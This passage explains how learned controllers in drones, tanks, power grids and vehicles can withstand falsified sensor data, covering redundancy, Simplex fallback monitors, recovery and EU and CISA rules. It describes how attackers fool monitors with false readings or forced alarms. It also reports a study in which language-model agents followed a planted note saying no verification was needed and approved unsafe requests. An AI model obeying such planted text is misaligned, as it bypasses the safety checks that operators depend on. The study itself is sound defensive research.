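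Five altimeters would be enough to correct two false ones, and the receiver can work out the speed from successive readings. No system with p sensors can correct p/2 or more false ones. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear plants can correct any number below that limit, but engineered systems like this drone can be exceptions.

Feedback can sometimes fix such an exception. Suppose a ground station monitors the drone over an open channel, while the drone's own controller gets true readings by wire. If the drone were really at 5 m, its controller would respond by descending, and the speed sensors would show this at the next step. All five sensors then help distinguish the two heights, so the ground station can correct for two false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for any controllable plant with a single command, engineers can choose a feedback gain that achieves this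 while keeping almost complete freedom over how the plant behaves.

### What redundancy costs

Tolerating q false sensors requires at least 2q + 1 sensors in total. The receiver may also need several successive readings to identify the state, although Fawzi and colleagues proved that using more than n readings never helps for a plant with n state variables. The drone has two state variables, so its limit is two readings.

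Computation is the larger problem, because the best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. The number of possible sets grows quickly, from ten pairs among five sensors to about 120 trillion sets of 24 among 50 sensors. No known method can find that smallest set efficiently in every case.

Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For five altimeters at one moment, this gives the median reading. However, the method can tolerate fewer false sensors than the full search, because sensors with larger readings have more weight. If four altimeters report in metres and one in feet, the one in feet counts 3.28 times as much. An attacker who controls it and one other altimeter has a total weight of 4.28, against 3 for the other three,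 and can set the result. Converting the units solves the problem here, but there may be no simple rescaling for a mixture of sensors that respond differently over time.

An attacker who knows the method still can't defeat it by choosing different false values, because the condition covers any values. The attacker has to control more sensors. Five altimeters of the same model may share a flaw or a default password, as the equipment at the Polish wind and solar farms did, and if all five send their readings through one gateway, an attacker there can change them all. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of false sensors stays the same while the receiver works out the state. They consider this realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than the calculation.

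### When a small permitted error is realistic

A small error bound describes noise, rounding and imperfect calibration well, but it does not cover attacks on an open channel. An attacker who can write an unsigned message can make the altitude read 50 m as easily as 10.1 m, which is why Fawzi and colleagues reject the assumption that disturbances are bounded.

The bound might still describe an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, but only if the alarm limits the total error, and many alarms do not. In the car example, the residual never exceeded 10 cm while the car drifted 2.5 m. A limit on how fast glucose readings could rise let the false reading climb from 120 to 180 in small steps. Rejecting impossible values does limit the total error, but usually not enough. If the drone's software accepts only altitudes within 4 m of the target, a false reading can still be wrong by 8 m, 80 times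 the error used in training.

An independent check can make the bound realistic. Software could reject any altitude reading that differs by more than 5 cm from that of a protected second altimeter accurate to 5 cm. Accepted readings would then be within 10 cm of the true altitude. The median reading of five altimeters would also be within 10 cm, as long as at least three are untampered and accurate to 10 cm. The speed reading needs similar protection, because the drone proof also assumes a limit on speed error.

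Delay uses up part of the error allowance. A drone climbing at 2 m/s moves 10 cm in 0.05 seconds, so an accurate altitude reading that arrives 0.05 seconds late is already off by the full 10 cm allowed. In a tank whose level changes by 1 mm a second, the same allowance would permit a delay of 100 seconds. If the attacker blocks the readings completely, the error has no fixed limit in either case.

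If a designer relies on the median, the proof depends on how many altimeters are accurate. The controller receives an altitude within its permitted error when two altimeters are false, but when three are false, the attacker can choose the altitude it receives. If a false reading makes the controller cut the thrust completely, a hovering drone falls 4.9 m in the first second.

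## Handing control to a simpler system and recovering

A drone might survive false altitude readings if its software detected the problem in time and stopped following the learned controller. A *fallback controller*, simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, would then fly the drone until they could trust the learned one again. The usual design for this is called Simplex. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Sha's 2001 work and describes its later use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

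### The switching rule

In a Simplex system, a learned controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor can switch control to a fallback controller. At every step, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe if it took over now, and switches before that is no longer possible. Engineers need to analyse only the fallback and the monitor, because the monitor doesn't have to evaluate whether the learned controller's commands are good.

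Suppose a tank overflows at 3.0 m, the level can rise by at most 0.02 m a second, and the fallback needs 15 seconds to stop the inflow. The water can rise another 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 m after the switch, so the monitor must switch by

3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7 m

If the gauge may read up to 0.2 m too low, a reading of 2.5 m could mean a true level of 2.7 m, so the monitor must switch at 2.5 m. If it checks the level only every five seconds, the water can rise another 0.1 m between checks, so the switching level falls to 2.4 m. Each allowance makes the tank safer but narrows the range of water levels in which the learned controller can operate.

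Like the error limits behind certified bounds, the 0.2 m allowance suits a worn gauge but not an attacker who can report any level.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it gave control back as soon as the reading fell below 2.5 m, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds, so engineers set a stricter limit for the return, such as 2.2 m.

### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a fighter jet

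In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems with neural networks as the learned controllers. The first balanced a rod on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the rod was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could certainly recover. It switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the network at 0.1. When a hard push caused the network to lose control of the rod, the fallback steadied it and the network took over again.

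The controller ran every 4 milliseconds, and a full exchange with the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, so the monitor also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. Nesti and colleagues point out that a monitor should predict the plant's next state, because a single bad command could take the plant beyond recovery. They left out this prediction to save time and never saw the problem in their tests. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that makes this prediction using a model of the plant.

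The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long. As an obstacle got closer, its fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback stopped it within 100 milliseconds. After a stop, a person had to approve returning control to the network.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course because the fallback slowed it near the walls. The network ran on a part of the computer with internet access, while the monitor and fallback ran on an isolated part without it. Other designs give the fallback its own hardware. *CyFence* (2025) recommends a second controller with no network connection.

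The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tested a related design on a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test scenarios flown over five flights in September 2024. Their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The system continually predicts how close the aircraft would come to its limits if it began that turn now. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises toward 1.

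The pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it did not cross the boundary of a forbidden area. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the pilot regained full control. The force on the pilot briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft did not respond exactly like the simple model used to design the system.

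These flights are good evidence that such a supervisor can work on a fast, complicated machine, but the supervised controller was a human pilot, and the sensors gave accurate readings throughout.

### When the monitor reads the same false data

Suppose the tank's true level is 2.9 m and an attacker makes the gauge report 2.0 m. The learned controller keeps filling the tank. The monitor receives the same 2.0 m reading, calculates that the tank has plenty of room, and leaves the learned controller in charge. Switching to the fallback would not help if it also relied on the gauge.

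The rover had this weakness too, because its monitor and its network used the same lidar distances. Falsified distances could have caused errors in both. The simulated attack changed only the network's commands.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured the effect in a simulated power network with 123 buses and 26 solar plants. A software agent asks to let some plants produce more, and a safety check calculates whether the voltage would stay within its limit. The attacker falsifies the plants' reports so that the voltage appears lower than it is. Every request in the test would bring the voltage close to its limit.

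| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's own data | 95% | 3% |
| Asks the same solar plants again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's data with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Looks for conflicts with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the voltage from independent meters and makes a small trial change | 3% | 22% |

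Asking for the data again did not help because the attacker sent the same false values. Independent meters helped much more when the check used their readings directly than when Xia fed them into the usual state estimate, where the false solar data largely outweighed them. The direct check added the rise that the request would cause to each meter's reading and compared the result with the limit. In a comparison with similar rates of false rejection, the direct check approved 8% of the unsafe requests and the state-estimate method approved 32%.

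An attacker who knew about the check could still get around it at first by making the solar plants report that they were already near full output. This lowered the predicted rise, and the check approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia then calculated the rise from the limits the operator had set for each plant, which the attacker couldn't falsify. The best remaining attack got 20% of unsafe requests through. An independent reading of the present state is therefore not enough if the prediction still depends on data the attacker can falsify.

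Errors in the operator's own records were also hard to catch. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase of the supply, the best check approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the independent meters had the same wrong labels. The trial change, in which the check applied part of the request and compared the actual change in voltage with the predicted one, helped.

In part of the study, three of Anthropic's Claude language models acted as the agent. When the models had access to the independent meters, they usually read them without being required to, and none of their decisions under attack caused a violation. But when a planted note stated that no verification was needed, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests, all of which the compulsory check blocked.

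### Forcing the fallback

An attacker can also make the monitor switch to the fallback when nothing is wrong. If the attacker reports a level of 2.6 m when the true level is 2.0 m, the fallback closes the inlet. This prevents an overflow, but the plant that draws water from the tank may run short.

Suppose the tank has a base of 2 m² and the inlet can deliver 40 litres a second, so the level rises by up to 0.02 m a second when nobody is drawing water. The plant uses 30 litres a second. If false alarms keep the inlet closed half the time, the average supply is at most 20 litres a second. The level then falls by at least 0.005 m a second on average, so the attacker can empty a tank that starts at 2.0 m in less than seven minutes without hiding a dangerous level or defeating the fallback.

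A better fallback makes this attack less useful. A fallback that reduced the inflow to the 30 litres a second that the plant uses would stop the level rising without letting the tank run dry. The rover's speed limits have a similar advantage over an immediate stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reviews an earlier variant called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary switches. That may help with accidental alarms, but an attacker who can write the readings can still trigger alarms deliberately.

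If a second, independent sensor must confirm each alarm, an attacker who controls only one sensor cannot trigger the fallback with a false alarm but can suppress a real one. For an overflow, it is usually safer to let either sensor trigger the fallback and to design a fallback that the plant can tolerate for a long time.

An emergency response can give attackers new ways in. After a fault, staff may switch equipment to maintenance mode or open a diagnostic connection. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) modelled this on a test bench that simulates the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. A planning program searched for ways an attacker could cause a critical failure. It found none when the model contained only attacks and faults, but found one when the model also included the plant's safety responses. The researchers then confirmed every step on the test bench. Operators should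 check what each emergency procedure connects or unlocks, and reverse those changes afterwards.

### Replacing compromised software with a learned copy

Shutting down a valve is often acceptable, but a drone in flight has to keep flying. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, July 2026) describes a recovery system that replaces the compromised part of a vehicle's software with a neural network that imitates that part. The system is designed for attacks that exploit memory errors, such as an overlong message that overwrites part of a program and lets the sender take control of it.

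Before the vehicle goes into service, the method has three steps:

1. A program divides the control software into compartments by task. The tested vehicles had between 12 and 26.
2. It records what goes into and comes out of each compartment during normal missions, more than 100 for each vehicle.
3. It trains a neural network to reproduce each compartment's behaviour.

If a separate detector finds an attack while the vehicle is running, Chameleon disables the affected compartment and uses its network instead. The network accepts only a fixed number of numerical inputs, so an overlong message can't overflow it in the same way.

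The researchers simulated five missions under attack and counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination.

| Response to the attack | Average distance from destination | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271 m | 0 of 5 |
| Replace the compartment's outputs with default values | 48.2 m | 0 of 5 |
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5 of 5 |

The default values came from Gecko, an earlier recovery system. Gecko can also use replacements that engineers write by hand, which might have done better, but the researchers didn't test those. Chameleon's worst result was 9.6 m, so its margin was small. On three real vehicles, it added an average of 8.5% to the processor's workload.

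In ten simulated missions without an attack, the vehicles ended an average of 5.4 m from their destinations after a network replaced one of the compartments. False alarms therefore did little harm, and an attacker would gain little by forcing the switch.

Chameleon reverses the usual Simplex arrangement by making the learned part the backup. Each network has about 230,000 parameters, so engineers can't analyse it as they would a simple fallback. The system also depends on the detector to find the attack and identify the right compartment. Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude falsified sensors and poisoned training data from the attacks they consider. A faithful copy of the software will respond to a false altitude reading just as the original would.

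### Finding out the plant's true state

A fallback can act sensibly only if it has a rough estimate of the plant's state. One way to get this is to calculate forward from the last trusted reading. Suppose a trusted gauge showed a tank level of 2.0 m before the attack, and protected flow meters show 31 litres a second entering the tank and 30 leaving. If this raises the level by 0.5 mm a second, it should be 2.3 m after ten minutes.

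This estimate becomes less accurate with time. If the two flow readings together may be wrong by 0.2 litres a second, the level could rise as fast as 0.6 mm a second. At that rate, it could reach the 2.7 m limit after about 19 minutes, so staff have to measure it by hand or reduce the inflow before then.

Spare sensors can also reveal the true state, as the five altimeters did for the drone. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, gives two ways to search for it. With too few spare sensors, several states may remain possible. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) computes the plausible states from recent commands and readings, then looks for a safe command. If one tank gauge shows 2.0 m and another 2.8 m, stopping the level from rising prevents an overflow in either case, and the staff can work out later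 which gauge was false.

A plant that changes slowly can give the backup controller time to take over. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a design in which the backup processes each message slightly later than the main controller. If a malicious message crashes the main controller, the system detects the crash before the backup processes the same message. During a half-second delay, the tank's level rises by at most 1 cm, but the same delay could be far too long for a balanced rod.

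Some attacks leave no way to recover automatically. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) studies a sorting line with two air-driven cylinders that push parts into place. In its examples, staff could sort by hand after an attack on one cylinder, but the method could no longer guarantee recovery when both were under attack.

### Restoring a model and returning control

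A learned model may be undamaged after a runtime attack and need only true data to work properly again. Data poisoning damages the model, so the operator has to replace it, and the latest backup may be poisoned too. If the detector described earlier, whose mean rose from 50 to 65, were retrained daily, a backup made a week before the attack ended would already have a mean of 61.5.

Operators need to keep older versions of the model and a protected record of the data behind each update. They can then find when the model began to drift, restore a version from before that date and retrain it without the suspect readings. If the attacker can still write to the channel, the restored model will go wrong in the same way. If engineers designed the controller from falsified recordings, there is no clean version to restore, so they have to make new recordings and design it again.

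Deciding when to return control is harder after an attack than after an accidental disturbance. The rod was safe again as soon as it was nearly upright, so the monitor could return control automatically. But an attacker can stop falsifying data, wait for the learned controller to come back, and start again. A low reading from the tank's gauge is weak evidence that the tank is safe if the attacker was falsifying that gauge's data.

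Before returning control to the learned controller, staff should confirm the level with an independent measurement and close the route the attacker used. They can also run the controller for a while disconnected from the valve and compare its commands with what they would expect. These steps take time, which is another reason to choose a fallback that can run the plant for days.

### What nine agencies recommend

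In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended many of these precautions for AI in industrial control. Their guidance is more general than the research and leaves the main design decisions to the operator.

| Recommendation | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in | Which readings need an independent check |
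| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The values, and which sensors the monitor should use |
| Add points where a person can intervene | How quickly that person must be able to act |
| Log the AI system's inputs, outputs and decisions | How long to keep the logs |
| Define a known good state and restore from backup when needed | Whether a backup dates from before the attack |

Letting data flow only out of the plant protects it if an attacker takes over the AI system. This doesn't protect the AI system from false readings, which leave the plant by the same route as true ones. The setup works better for a model that advises staff than for one that has to send commands to a valve.

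For AI that changes the control rules directly, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to prompt a person to step in, but warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the tank, the level could rise by 1.2 m in the minute an operator might need to read an alarm and respond. The switch to the fallback therefore has to be automatic, though a person can decide when to switch back. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so they need to practise manual control if it is the fallback.

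All of this is voluntary, as the document states. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that keeping physical operations running should be a central aim of AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration are also non-binding.

### What the EU will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one possible way to make a system robust, but doesn't require a fallback controller. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its developers must also reduce the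 risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include safety components used to manage road traffic or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a water plant's machine-learning controller could be covered while its attack detector is not. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

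These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including the infrastructure above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Systems already in use on the starting date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private water company that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the article's requirements on poisoning.
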